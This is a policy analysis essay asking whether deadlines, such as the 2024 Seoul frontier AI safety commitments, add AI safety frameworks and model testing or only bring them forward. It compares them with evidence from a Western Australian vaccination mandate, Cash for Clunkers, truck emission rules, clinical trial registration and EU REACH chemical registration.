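AI companies faced a voluntary deadline before any of the legal ones. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, which gave them almost nine months. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, but set no date for those reports.

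MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that four more companies had signed just before the deadline: the American start-up Magic, Nvidia, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. The table lists when each of the 20 companies published its framework. The last column shows the score that Stelling and colleagues later gave each framework for how fully it sets out a risk management system, judged against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

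| Company | Signed | Framework published | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 | 34% |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 | 33% |
| Google | May 2024 | May 2024, just before the summit | 20% |
| Magic | February 2025 | July 2024 | 11% |
| Naver | May 2024 | 2024 | 10% |
| Meta | May 2024 | February 2025 | 21% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | May 2024 | February 2025 | 24% |
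| Cohere (Canada) | May 2024 | February 2025 | 8% |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 | 18% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | February 2025 | 18% |
| xAI | May 2024 | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | 16% |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | By March 2025 | 16% |
| IBM, Samsung | May 2024 | Related documents only | – |
| Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | May 2024 | None by December 2025 | – |
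| MiniMax, 01.AI | February 2025 | None by December 2025 | – |

The dates of the four earliest frameworks come from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), and Naver's comes from the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Sources disagree about how many companies broke the promise because they count different things. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework and treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 as having failed, which matches METR's six plus those two.

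The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged compliance more strictly. Nine days after the summit opened, it reported that ten of the original 16 signatories had not fulfilled every part of the commitment. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework, and xAI, which had only a draft.

xAI's draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company said that it would publish a revised version within three months, but took six. The final version was fuller in some respects. METR's comparisons credit it with conditions for halting a deployment and with accountability measures, neither of which METR had found in the draft. However, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had removed the specific thresholds. They add that Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI met its deadline with a document that would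 have constrained it, and replaced that document after building a model that crossed the line.

### New frameworks or earlier ones?

Thirteen of the original signatories had no framework when they signed. Naver published one in 2024, five more companies followed in February 2025, and xAI produced its draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced over half of the known frameworks in 2025. It is hard to explain so many publications in one month, after a long quiet period, without the deadline. But the deadline might only have affected when these companies published.

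Between September 2023 and July 2024, four companies published frameworks without first signing a commitment in Seoul, or roughly one every three months. At that rate, about three more companies would have published between March and December 2025, but none did. METR counted the same twelve companies with published frameworks at the start and end of that period.

We would expect a gap like this if the deadline had moved publications forward, but also if it had persuaded every company open to persuasion, leaving only those that would never publish. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what Microsoft or Amazon had planned before May 2024.

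Later laws make it even harder to tell whether the Seoul deadline added frameworks or only moved them earlier. Any company that published in February 2025 and is covered by SB 53 would have needed a framework by January 2026 anyway, so the deadline may have moved publication forward by about eleven months at most. Companies below the law's revenue threshold don't have this duty, so their frameworks are more likely to be additional. This comparison assumes the law would have been the same without the Seoul commitments. Lawmakers modelled the duty on frameworks that companies had already published, and without the commitments they might have written a different law or none.

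The deadline did not obviously produce worse frameworks. The median score is 20% for the five companies that published before 2025 and 18% for the seven that published in 2025. The gap might have been wider when the frameworks were first published, since Stelling and colleagues scored revised versions of some of them. They had also helped write G42's framework. They found that most companies kept considerable discretion by using phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

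A framework includes plans for testing, but publishing it does not show that any test took place. In March 2025 METR found no schedule for evaluations in the frameworks of Meta, Cohere or Nvidia. Meta had been testing Llama for weapons risks since at least 2024, so its framework may have described existing work. The Seoul deadline clearly led companies to publish more frameworks by February 2025, but there is no comparable evidence that it led them to run more tests.

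### Where a mandate would add most

The likely effect of a legal duty to test depends on what each developer already does. Suppose one developer runs 40 tests on each new model, another runs 5, and a law requires 30. If both comply, the first adds no tests and the second adds 25, so the average increase of 12.5 doesn't describe either developer.

A mandate would therefore probably add few tests at first for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is more likely to change which models they count as needing a report and when they publish those reports, such as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was delayed by three weeks. The larger benefit may come later, if the mandate prevents cuts like the shorter testing reported at OpenAI in April 2025. For example, if a developer that runs 40 tests per model would have cut them to 20 within two years, a legal minimum of 30 would preserve ten tests per model,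 even though the total would still fall.

Developers that test little have far more room to improve, but under California's law a company that runs 5 tests can promise only 5. The EU's AI Act should affect such a company more, because the Act requires evaluations regardless of what the company has promised.

Some of these developers may also fall below the compute and revenue thresholds in the state laws. Start-ups that ignored the Seoul deadline, such as Inflection AI and 01.AI, are less likely to meet those thresholds than Google or OpenAI. California's mandate therefore applies most fully to the companies that were already doing the most testing.

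## What did a vaccination deadline in Western Australia show?

Nobody knows what the AI companies would have published without the Seoul deadline. We can make a much better estimate of what would have happened without a 2021 vaccination deadline in Western Australia, because it applied to one school year and not the year below. Martinenghi and colleagues used the younger students to estimate what the older ones would have done, and concluded that the deadline brought vaccinations forward by weeks without adding any. The evidence that vaccinations happened earlier is strong, but the evidence that the deadline added none is weaker, because nearly everyone in both years had a dose within three months, which left little room for a difference between them.

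### A vaccine requirement for a party

Every November, thousands of students who have just finished school gather in the coastal town of Dunsborough for an event called Leavers. In 2021, the Western Australian government required everyone attending to have had a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 21 November. Students who refused the vaccine would miss some concerts and beach parties, but would risk a fine only if they attended anyway.

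The requirement was meant to prevent an outbreak at the event. In the WA Department of Health's *Mandatory Vaccination for School Leavers Event* (2021), the state's chief health officer explained that about 9,000 people would mix in crowds and that tracing their contacts would be extremely difficult. On 4 October, only 33.7% of the state's 17- and 18-year-olds had received a first dose. He recommended requiring one dose because seven weeks might be too short for two. Moving vaccinations earlier was essential, since a dose in January could not protect anyone at a party in November. A dose on the last permitted day satisfied the rule but would not have helped much, because immunity takes a week or two to develop.

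Students had little other reason to hurry. WA had closed its borders and had almost no COVID-19, with 15 active cases on 6 October and none on 10 November.

The state's premier first suggested a requirement on 1 October. Martinenghi and colleagues date the formal announcement to 15 November, but the WA Department of Health (2021) was already describing the new directions on 8 October. Students therefore had about six weeks' notice, and some probably reacted well before 15 November. This doesn't undermine the estimates, because they begin before the premier's first remark.

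### Comparing students by date of birth

WA enforces its school starting age strictly, so in 2021 students born between July 2003 and June 2004 were in Year 12, the final year, and those born in the next twelve months were in Year 11. A student born in late June 2004 was hardly older than one born in early July, but only the June student was graduating and faced the rule.

With a cutoff like this, researchers can use a regression discontinuity design. They plot the vaccination rate for each month of birth, fit one line to the months before the cutoff and another to the months after it, and measure the jump between the lines at the cutoff. The lines allow for older teenagers being somewhat more likely to get vaccinated anyway. On the day of the deadline, the average rate was 11.2 percentage points higher in Year 12 than in Year 11. After adjusting for the trend with age, Martinenghi and colleagues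 estimated that the rule had caused 9.3 points of that difference (95% confidence interval 7.8 to 10.8).

The data came from Australia's national vaccination register, linked to the census, and covered about 46,000 students. When the researchers used only students born within two months of the cutoff, the estimate fell to 7.4 points, with a much wider interval, from 2.8 to 12.

The study also reports the effect as a 12.7% increase, which implies that about 73% of the final-year students would have had a dose by the deadline without the rule, compared with about 82% with it. A simple before-and-after comparison would have greatly overstated the effect, because vaccination was spreading quickly among all teenagers. Coverage rose by almost 50 percentage points between 4 October and the deadline, about five times the rule's estimated effect.

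The 9.3 points are an average over the whole year group, including students who never planned to go to Dunsborough. If the rule influenced only those who did, and they were 9,000 of about 23,000 final-year students, its effect on them would have been about 24 points. A weak penalty can evidently prompt many people to act quickly if it affects something they care about.

### Repeating the estimate every day

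To separate early vaccinations from extra ones, Martinenghi and colleagues repeated the calculation for every day from 1 June 2021 to 21 May 2022, six months after the deadline. Each day's estimate is a value of D, here in percentage points of coverage.

The estimates stayed close to zero until the premier's remark, climbed to 9.3 points at the deadline and then returned to zero as the younger students caught up. The researchers conclude that students who responded to the rule got vaccinated as much as 46 to 80 days earlier than they otherwise would have. The lower figure is based on when the estimated effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the higher one on when the actual vaccination rates had almost met.

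Day 80 is the safer estimate of when the rule's effect had disappeared. On day 46, 94.9% of Year 12 and 90.5% of Year 11 had a first dose, a gap of 4.4 points. Age accounted for about two points of the raw gap at the deadline. If it accounted for as much on day 46, more than two points of the rule's effect remained. The study also reports that the effect disappeared in "about one month", which is hard to reconcile with either day 46 or day 80.

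Neither figure is the average time by which the deadline brought vaccinations forward, because some students would otherwise have had their dose a day after the deadline and others more than two months after it. If the gap had closed at a steady rate over 80 days, the students who made up the 9.3 points would otherwise have been vaccinated an average of 40 days after the deadline.

### Could something else have caused the rise?

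The comparison fails if the two year groups differed in some other way at the time. Martinenghi and colleagues checked whether parents had manipulated which year their children were in, and found no unusual number of students born just on one side of the cutoff. They also found no effect on the day of the premier's first remark (an estimate of 0.0 points, with a standard error of 0.9). Easier access to vaccines is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the walk-in clinics were open to both years.

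Exams are a more serious concern, because only Year 12 had final exams. Students might have put off vaccination to avoid side effects during exams, then got vaccinated as soon as they finished. The written exams ended on 19 November, two days before the deadline, so a rush after exams would look much like a rush to meet the deadline.

Exams may have affected which days students went to get vaccinated, but they probably didn't cause most of the rise. Around one exam period, the daily estimate rose to 1.26 points and then fell to −1.15, and neither value was statistically distinguishable from zero. Around the other, the curve bent slightly but kept climbing until the deadline. Year 12 had no lasting deficit and moved far ahead of Year 11, whereas students who were only waiting for exams to end should have fallen behind first and then drawn level.

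### Almost nobody left to persuade

By day 80, 98.7% of Year 12 students and 98.2% of Year 11 students had received a first dose. If Year 12 would also have reached 98.2% without the deadline, the deadline could have raised its coverage by at most 1.8 percentage points, because only 1.8% of its students would have remained unvaccinated.

This is a ceiling problem, because a study has almost no room to find a net effect when almost everyone eventually acts. Year 12's final coverage was half a percentage point higher, which could easily be due to age. But if the rule caused that difference, it led more than a quarter of the students who would otherwise have stayed unvaccinated to get a dose. Where 30% of students would otherwise never have had a dose, an effect on the same share of them would have raised coverage by about eight points.

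The result therefore rules out a large net effect among these students, but it doesn't show whether deadlines can persuade people who would otherwise never act. A study of AI developers that already run nearly all the tests a law requires would have the same weakness.

### Later mandates also reached the younger students

The younger students show what would have happened without the Leavers rule only if nothing else pushed them to catch up. But WA was introducing other mandates at the same time. On 20 October, a month before the Leavers deadline, it announced vaccination requirements for about 60% of the state's workforce, according to the WA Government's *Mandatory COVID-19 vaccination policy to further protect WA* (2021). The industries listed in the WA Government's *Mandatory COVID-19 vaccinations* (2021) include supermarkets, cafés, fast-food restaurants and department stores, where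 many teenagers work. Proof-of-vaccination rules for customers followed in January, spreading from Perth and neighbouring Peel to the whole state, according to the WA Government's *Proof of vaccination to be expanded State-wide from January 31* (2022).

| Date | Days after the Leavers deadline | New requirement | Year 12 with a first dose | Year 11 with a first dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2021 | 0 | First dose to attend Leavers | About 82% | About 73% |
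| 31 December 2021 | 40 | First dose to work in supermarkets, cafés, shops and other listed industries | – | – |
| 4 January 2022 | 44 | Proof of vaccination at nightclubs, large events and some other venues in Perth and Peel | – | – |
| 6 January 2022 | 46 | – | 94.9% | 90.5% |
| 31 January 2022 | 71 | Two doses for anyone aged 16 or over to enter cafés, cinemas, gyms and other venues across the state | – | – |
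| 9 February 2022 | 80 | – | 98.7% | 98.2% |

All the Year 11 students in the study were at least 16 by the end of January, so the state-wide rule applied to all of them. Some of those who caught up may have been vaccinated only because a later mandate required it. If so, the Leavers rule could have had a net effect in a state with no other mandates, but the later mandates hid that effect by bringing the younger students to the same level.

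Coverage in Year 11 rose by about 17 points between the Leavers deadline and 6 January, before the state-wide venue rule took effect, so that rule probably explains little of this first rise. The job requirements could explain some of it. The venue rule may have contributed more to the last eight points, and the arrival of the Omicron variant may also have contributed. Comparing Year 11 students who worked in the listed industries with those who did not would help separate these causes.

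Interviews with adults confirm that WA's job mandates led some people to get vaccinated. For *‘COVID Is Coming, and I’m Bloody Scared’* (2023), Roberts, Deml and Attwell interviewed 14 people whose health conditions raised their risk from COVID-19. Two had accepted a vaccine only because of a mandate, and two others still refused. In *Impact of Covid vaccine mandates* (2023), Attwell reports that mandates changed the behaviour of five of 17 holdouts. These samples are tiny and include no school students, but they make it risky to assume that everyone in Year 11 would have got vaccinated unprompted.

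The study's conclusion should be that the Leavers rule added no detectable vaccinations beyond those that the state's other policies and people's own plans would have produced by February.

### When requirements and payments add vaccinations

Studies elsewhere have found effects that lasted longer or had not faded when the data ended. Canada's provinces announced proof-of-vaccination rules for restaurants, bars and similar places in August and September 2021. By then, more than 80% of eligible Canadians had a first dose, and the rest had passed up the chance for weeks or months. Those unvaccinated Canadians were less likely to be about to get vaccinated than the WA students, two-thirds of whom had no dose when their rule was announced.

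The rules were followed by a surge in first doses. *The Impact Of Provincial Proof-Of-Vaccination Policies On Age-Specific First-Dose Uptake* found that the surge was short-lived and strongest among people under 50. A short surge can still produce a lasting gain in the number of people vaccinated. That gain shrinks only if weekly first doses later fall below the level they would have reached without the rules.

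Estimates of the gain by the end of October 2021 range from about 3 percentage points in Canada to 5 in Germany, 8 in France and 12 in Italy, and show little sign of such a fall. But for most of the Canadian provinces, the data covered only six to ten weeks after the announcement. A study that stopped ten weeks after WA's directions of 8 October would have ended in mid-December, before the younger students had caught up, and could have counted vaccinations that were only moved earlier as additional ones.

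School-entry rules in the United States lasted much longer than the Leavers rule. By January 2015, 46 states required children to have a booster against tetanus, diphtheria and whooping cough before entering middle school, at about age 11 or 12. *Direct and Spillover Effects of Middle School Vaccination Requirements* (Carpenter and Lawler, 2017) compared states that introduced the requirement at different times. The requirement raised the share of children who got the booster between the ages of 10 and 12 by more than 13 percentage points, even though every state allowed medical exemptions and most allowed religious ones.

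That figure alone doesn't separate the two effects either, since a child who would otherwise have had the booster at 14 counts as a gain. But the requirements had a clear effect on health. Carpenter and Lawler first estimated that whooping cough had fallen by 53% in the whole population, then reduced the estimate to about 32% in the journal version (2019). Vaccination against human papillomavirus also rose, although the great majority of these states did not require it. Parents may have learned about the vaccine when they took their children for the compulsory booster.

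The clearest evidence separating added vaccinations from those only moved earlier comes from a payment, not a mandate. *Incentives to Vaccinate* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2024) found that a guaranteed $20 raised uptake of a COVID-19 booster by 13 points in the short run and 9 in the long run. So about four points were vaccinations that would have happened later anyway, and nine were new. These people had already accepted earlier doses, so few of them can have been firmly opposed to vaccination. Many had probably just not got round to the booster, and a small incentive was enough.

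In a later analysis, Campos-Mercade and coauthors found that lottery prizes also raised long-run uptake, while "prosocial" incentives, which appeal to a wish to help others, mainly made people get vaccinated sooner. They also tried to predict the long-run effects from other measures closely correlated with eventual vaccination, but the predictions were inaccurate, so researchers apparently have to wait to learn the net effect.

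Across these cases, a net effect seems most likely where many people would otherwise never act, because they object or keep putting it off. A lasting requirement also helps. The Leavers rule stopped mattering once the event ended, whereas a school-entry rule still applies to next year's children. Martinenghi and colleagues attribute their result to procrastination, since a deadline gives people who already intend to act a reason to do it now but doesn't answer the objections of those who don't.

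A harsher penalty for refusing can persuade some objectors, but not all. In October 2021 New Zealand announced vaccination requirements for health, education and corrections workers, with first-dose deadlines in November (Meehan, 2024). Some workers still refused, though it meant giving up far more than a party. *Employment effects of vaccine mandate defiance* found lasting harm to the health and education workers who refused, with fewer in work and lower wages for those who were.

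### Why an AI test is different from a first dose

AI developers that already test thoroughly are like the WA students, while those that test very little are more like the Canadians who were still unvaccinated in August 2021.

The comparison fails in an important respect because a person can have a first dose only once. A dose in November replaces the one that would have come in January, but a developer that tests one AI model early still has the next one to test. There is also no natural limit to how many tests a developer can run on a model, although the share of models tested can't exceed 100%.

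The school-entry rules are a closer match because a new class arrives every year. Suppose a rule leads 130 children in each class to get a booster at 11 instead of at 13. The rule adds no boosters, but once it has been in force for two years, 260 more children are protected at any given time than would be without it.

The same can happen with AI models. If a developer releases one model a month and a rule moves each model's tests from a month after release to just before it, the total number of tests hardly changes. But users no longer have the one untested model they would otherwise always have had. The effect of moving tests earlier is brief with a one-off deadline but permanent when the deadline recurs with every release.

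Repetition also makes effects harder to measure, because one round can influence whether there is another. *Dynamic regression discontinuity* (2024) discusses this problem for Californian school bonds, where the outcome of one vote can affect whether officials propose another. It shows that separating the direct effect of one round from the effects of later ones requires strong assumptions. Martinenghi and colleagues avoided the problem by studying only first doses and a single party.

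Attwell observes that compliance with Western Australia's COVID-19 vaccine requirements did not last, pointing to lower uptake of the fourth dose, which was voluntary. In *Using Aboriginal participatory action research within a mixed methods study*, 48% of the women surveyed said the workplace mandate had strongly influenced their decision to get vaccinated, and 52% intended to have no doses beyond those it required. If AI developers respond to testing rules in the same way, they will stop running the extra tests when the rules end.

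## What have deadlines done to buying, registration and testing in other industries?

Companies and researchers buy, test and publish repeatedly, as AI developers do, so their response to deadlines may be a closer guide than that of people getting a first vaccine dose. A 2009 subsidy for new cars in the United States led people to buy months earlier but added almost no purchases. American trucking companies probably bought trucks early to avoid a 2007 emission standard. A 2005 deadline for registering medical trials caused a rush of late entries, but registration also stayed higher afterwards. The EU's deadlines for chemical safety data brought in thousands of files, though many of the tests in them were old.

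### Cash for Clunkers

From 24 July to 24 August 2009, the US government's Cash for Clunkers programme paid car dealers $3,500 to $4,500 each time a customer traded in an old, inefficient vehicle for a more efficient new one. It subsidised 677,842 purchases and cost $2.85 billion. The country was in a recession, and the government wanted people to buy cars sooner.

Some of those customers would have bought a car that summer anyway. To estimate how many, Mian and Sufi compared 957 American cities (*The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, 2010). They divided the number of eligible old vehicles in each city in 2008 by the number of new cars its residents bought in 2004, because people in some cities replace their cars more often. Cities with few eligible vehicles show roughly what would have happened without the subsidy.

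Before the programme, sales had followed a similar path in the cities with the most eligible vehicles and those with the fewest. In August 2009 they rose to almost 20% above the 2008 monthly average in the first group, but only slightly in the second. Mian and Sufi estimate that the subsidy caused about 360,000 extra purchases in July and August (370,000 in the 2012 journal version of *The effects of fiscal stimulus*). The other 318,000 or so subsidised customers would have bought a car in those two months anyway, so the government spent about $7,900 for each extra purchase.

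Then, for at least five months, the cities with many eligible vehicles bought fewer cars than the others. Their lead in total purchases fell from 40% of an average month's sales at the end of August to 5% by the end of March 2010. This reversal took about seven months. The President's Council of Economic Advisers had expected it to take five years, and the agency that ran the programme had expected three.

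By June 2010, the estimated effect on total purchases was slightly below zero, but its 95% confidence interval extends up to about two-fifths of the initial rise. The data therefore rule out that most of the extra purchases were new rather than moved earlier, but some could have been.

Cities with many old cars were poorer and more rural than other cities, although the financial crisis had hurt them less. Adjusting for these differences raised the estimate of extra purchases only from 340,000 to 380,000. Mian and Sufi also repeated the analysis as if the programme had begun in other months, going back to 2005, and never found as large a rise or as sharp a fall.

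Mian and Sufi's method can detect a lasting effect when there is one. They used the mortgage crisis to test whether random differences between cities would accumulate and make any effect seem to fade over time. Cities where household debt had grown fastest before the crisis bought fewer cars once it began, and their total purchases never caught up during the period studied.

The main objection to the study is that comparing cities can't detect an effect that all of them share. If the subsidy had lifted the whole economy, sales would have risen in the comparison cities too. Mian and Sufi acknowledge this limit. They found no sign that the subsidy improved employment, house prices or loan defaults in the cities it affected most. Employment did recover somewhat faster in cities with many car workers, but the government had rescued General Motors and Chrysler a few months earlier, so the subsidy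 may not have been the cause.

### Buying trucks to avoid a rule

Unlike the car buyers, who hurried to get a payment, trucking companies had a reason to buy early to avoid higher costs. In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set strict limits on pollution from new heavy diesel engines, starting with the 2007 model year. The limit on soot and other particles fell by 90%, and the limit on nitrogen oxides, phased in until 2010, fell by more than 90%. The EPA expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. A company that bought a truck before the change could keep running the older engine for as long as the truck lasted.

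Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, explain the incentive to buy early with a model of the freight market. A company buys a truck if it expects the profits over the truck's lifetime to cover the price. When a rule makes new trucks more expensive, companies run fewer of them and freight rates rise. A truck bought at the old price just before the rule will earn those higher rates, so companies buy early until the additional trucks lower current freight rates enough to cancel the advantage. They then need fewer new trucks after the rule starts, and in the model later sales fall by exactly the number bought early.

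The early purchases lower freight rates, which pushes the oldest and dirtiest trucks into retirement and reduces pollution. But the trucks bought early also replace cleaner ones that companies would have bought later. In the journal version, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018) estimate that companies bought 31,164 more trucks ahead of the standard, causing up to $118 million in environmental damage over the trucks' lifetimes.

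The researchers had no good comparison group, because Canada adopted the same standard at the same time, Mexico adopted one a model year later, and car sales respond differently to oil prices and the economy. Instead, they predicted monthly sales of the heaviest class of truck from oil prices and economic output, with adjustments for each year and each month of the year. Sales were about 4,450 a month higher than predicted in the seven months before July 2007, which the researchers treated as the start of the standard, and about 5,230 a month lower than predicted in the seven months after. The difference in size between the rise and the fall is small enough that it could be due to chance.

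However, July may be the wrong date. Freeman, Robo and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales*, used January 2007, as had a 2021 study for the EPA. Sales reports from the time fit January better. Heavy truck sales fell from 284,008 in 2006 to 150,965 in 2007, according to FleetOwner's *Learning from 2007, preparing for 2010* (2008). Sales in the first half of 2007 were already 37.8% lower than a year earlier, according to Reiskin (2007) in *June Truck Sales Plunge 57.9%*.

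Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins find a peak in early 2007, when sales had already collapsed, because their adjustment for each year absorbs most of the drop from 2006. Early 2007 looks strong only compared with the rest of a weak year. The adjustment also forces the gaps between actual and predicted sales to add up to zero within each year, so a peak in those gaps in the first half of 2007 has to come with a slump in the second. They also estimated the two periods directly, which avoids the strict cancellation but leaves July as the only month of 2007 outside both periods. The close match between the peak and the slump is therefore weak evidence that every early purchase replaced a later one.

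Freeman and colleagues used cars and light trucks as their comparison group. With a January start, they found that sales of the heaviest trucks were 45% higher than expected in 2006 and 23% lower in 2007. Applied to the annual totals, those percentages imply normal sales of about 196,000 trucks a year, with about 88,000 more sold in 2006 and 45,000 fewer in 2007. By this rough calculation, the drop in 2007 offset only about half of the rise in 2006. The other half may have come out of later sales, or 2006 may have been a strong year for other reasons.

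In a report commissioned by three environmental groups, Freeman and colleagues conclude that there is no firm evidence of early buying. They point out that most of the fall came in the second half of 2007, and that truck sales usually drop before a recession, as they may have before the one that began around the start of 2008. Neither point rules out early buying. Buyers typically receive a truck two to six months after ordering it, so some trucks with older engines could still have been arriving in early 2007. And a coming recession explains low sales in 2007 better than unusually high sales in 2006.

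Kenny Vieth, an industry analyst at ACT Research, called the report's conclusion nonsense, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Environmental Group Says ‘No Evidence’ of Truck Prebuys* (2022). Early buying probably explains part of the 2006 peak, since some analysts had openly advised companies to buy early, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Estimates of how many of the heaviest trucks were bought early range from zero, in the study for the EPA, to 119,000, in a 2008 study by the consultancy NERA.

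Other emission standards had less consistent effects. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before an earlier standard took effect in October 2002. Freeman and colleagues found lower sales than expected in the same period. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no response as strong to the standards of 1998, 2002 or 2010, and suggest that the 2007 standard was different because the technology was expensive and unfamiliar. They would not expect early buying before a fuel-efficiency rule that saves truck owners more than it costs them.

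Doubt about whether a rule will take effect as written may also affect early buying. In *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?*, Lockridge (2026) reported that some companies were considering a small early purchase before new limits due in 2027, while the industry expected the EPA to change the rule.

### Registering clinical trials

Researchers can't easily avoid a rule set by the journals they want to publish in. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include some of the world's leading medical journals, announced that these journals would stop publishing trials missing from a public registry. *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research* described the committee's two deadlines that month. Trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register before the first patient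 joined, and older trials had until 13 September 2005.

Registration matters because researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. *Registration of randomized controlled trials in nursing journals* cites estimates that up to half of all trials are never published. A public entry made at the start of a trial lets others see that it exists and check whether the researchers later changed the outcome they had planned to measure, perhaps because the original one showed no benefit.

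Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries in the main American registry before and after the 13 September deadline for registering older trials. The total rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, with most of the rise in the weeks around the deadline.

The study had no comparison group, but some details connect the rise to the editors' rule. American law already required companies to register certain drug trials for serious diseases. Of the trials that companies added, 45% were outside the category of drug studies the law covered, compared with 4% of those they had registered by May, which suggests that companies were not only catching up with the law. Universities, foundations and similar bodies went from 273 registered trials of treatments to 4,825, and about half of the trials they added took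 place outside the United States.

Many of these 9,561 entries described research that was already under way, which the deadline only made visible. Zarin and colleagues did not separate old trials from new ones, but later growth allows a rough estimate. *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007) reports that the registry held 36,249 trials by May 2007. That is an average of about 700 new entries a month after October 2005. If researchers were already starting trials at that rate in the summer of 2005, about 3,300 of the 9,561 entries were new trials and about 6,300 were older ones.

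The same figures suggest a lasting change. The registry gained an average of about 200 trials a month between its creation in 2000 and May 2005, and more than three times as many after the backlog had cleared. Some of that increase may have other causes, since registration was already growing and the World Health Organization had begun to promote it. But if the deadline had only moved registrations earlier, the monthly rate should then have fallen below its earlier level, and it stayed well above it.

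The late entries were also useful. Registering a trial from 2003 added no research, but it made the trial public, and nobody would have heard of it otherwise.

However, many of the entries contained little information. Before the deadline, 91% of entries from the pharmaceutical company Merck used a phrase such as "investigational drug" instead of the treatment's specific name. By October, Merck had corrected almost all of them. Across the industry, the share of entries with this fault fell from 10% to 2%.

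Companies were less forthcoming about what their trials would measure, leaving that field blank in 24% of the trials they registered between May and October. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of its 224 new trials, and Novartis for only 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues examined 657 completed fields from the ten largest drug companies. Only 31% gave both a specific measure and when researchers would take it, such as deaths from any cause within 30 days. Another 17% were as vague as "clinical response". The journal editors had already warned that they would treat an entry with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate (ICMJE, 2005).

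Later studies show that practice fell short of the rule. Among 698 trials published in five journals that had founded the committee, 96% gave a registration number but only 60% had registered in advance, according to *Registration of randomized controlled trials in nursing journals*. More than a third of the registered trials therefore had a number but lost much of the benefit of registration, because researchers who register late can choose their main outcome after seeing some of the data. Compliance was weaker across a wider range of journals. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites one study that found no registration for 28% of trials in ten high-impact journals, and another that found none for 39% of trials in a broader sample. Nearly twenty years after the deadline, only 40% of the 92 urology journals surveyed in *Endorsement of reporting guidelines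 and clinical trial registration across urological medical journals* required registration.

The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody knew how many trials existed in 2005. Zarin and colleagues could count the registered trials but could not calculate their share of all trials. Even after a large rise in entries, the proportion of trials still unregistered could have been large or small.

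### Safety data for chemicals

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, goes further than the editors' rule because it can require new tests. Earlier European law required tests mainly for chemicals introduced after 1981, so many older ones stayed on sale for decades with little safety data. REACH took effect in 2007 and required companies to register both old and new chemicals that they made or imported in amounts of at least one tonne a year. Each registration includes safety data, and companies can't legally sell a chemical covered by this requirement unless it is registered.

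For chemicals already on the market, the deadline depended mainly on how much of the chemical a company made or imported each year:

| Deadline | Yearly amount per company |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more, plus smaller amounts of some of the most hazardous chemicals |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 to 100 tonnes |

REACH set calendar deadlines for registering existing chemicals. A company introducing a new chemical had to register it before starting production or import, which was equivalent to a deadline tied to the product's release.

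A company could complete its file without running any new tests. It could use studies from decades earlier, share data with other companies that sold the same chemical, or argue that results for a similar chemical also applied to its own, a method called "read-across". REACH encourages these approaches because it treats tests on vertebrate animals as a last resort. The number of files submitted at each deadline is therefore a poor measure of how many new tests were run.

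REACH also delays some of the most demanding tests until after the deadline. For many long-term animal studies, a company must submit a proposal in its file and wait for the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) to approve it before starting. Suppose a company needs ten results. It finds seven in old studies, runs one short test and proposes two long ones. At the deadline, it has run one new test. If ECHA approves both proposals, the total eventually reaches three. Counting at the deadline would therefore understate the rule's lasting effect, whereas it would exaggerate the lasting effect of Cash for Clunkers.

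ECHA first checks only whether a file is complete, not the quality of its data. It then examines a sample of files more closely. The law originally required it to examine at least 5% of the files in each tonnage band, and the EU later raised that minimum to 20%. In these closer checks, ECHA has often found that required safety data were missing or that a company had not justified its use of read-across. It can then order the company to supply the information, which may mean running a new test years after the deadline.

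These checks show that a company could register a chemical on time and keep selling it while its safety data fell short of the standard. They don't give a failure rate for all files, because ECHA selects many that it suspects of having gaps.

It is also hard to tell how many of the eventual tests were additional. Many probably were, because companies had left older chemicals untested for a long time, but that history doesn't show how many. A researcher might compare chemicals just above and just below 1,000 tonnes, much as the Western Australian study compared students born on either side of a cutoff. But companies choose how much they produce, and some may have stayed below a threshold to gain time or to avoid the heavier data requirements for larger amounts.

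### Which parts apply to AI testing?

| Case | What moved | What lasted | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for Clunkers | About 360,000 car purchases, mostly by seven months or less | No detectable increase in total purchases | The payment ended, and people who had just bought a car didn't need another |
| 2007 truck standard | A disputed number of truck purchases | Older engines stayed in use for the lifetime of the trucks | The rule exempted trucks that companies had already bought |
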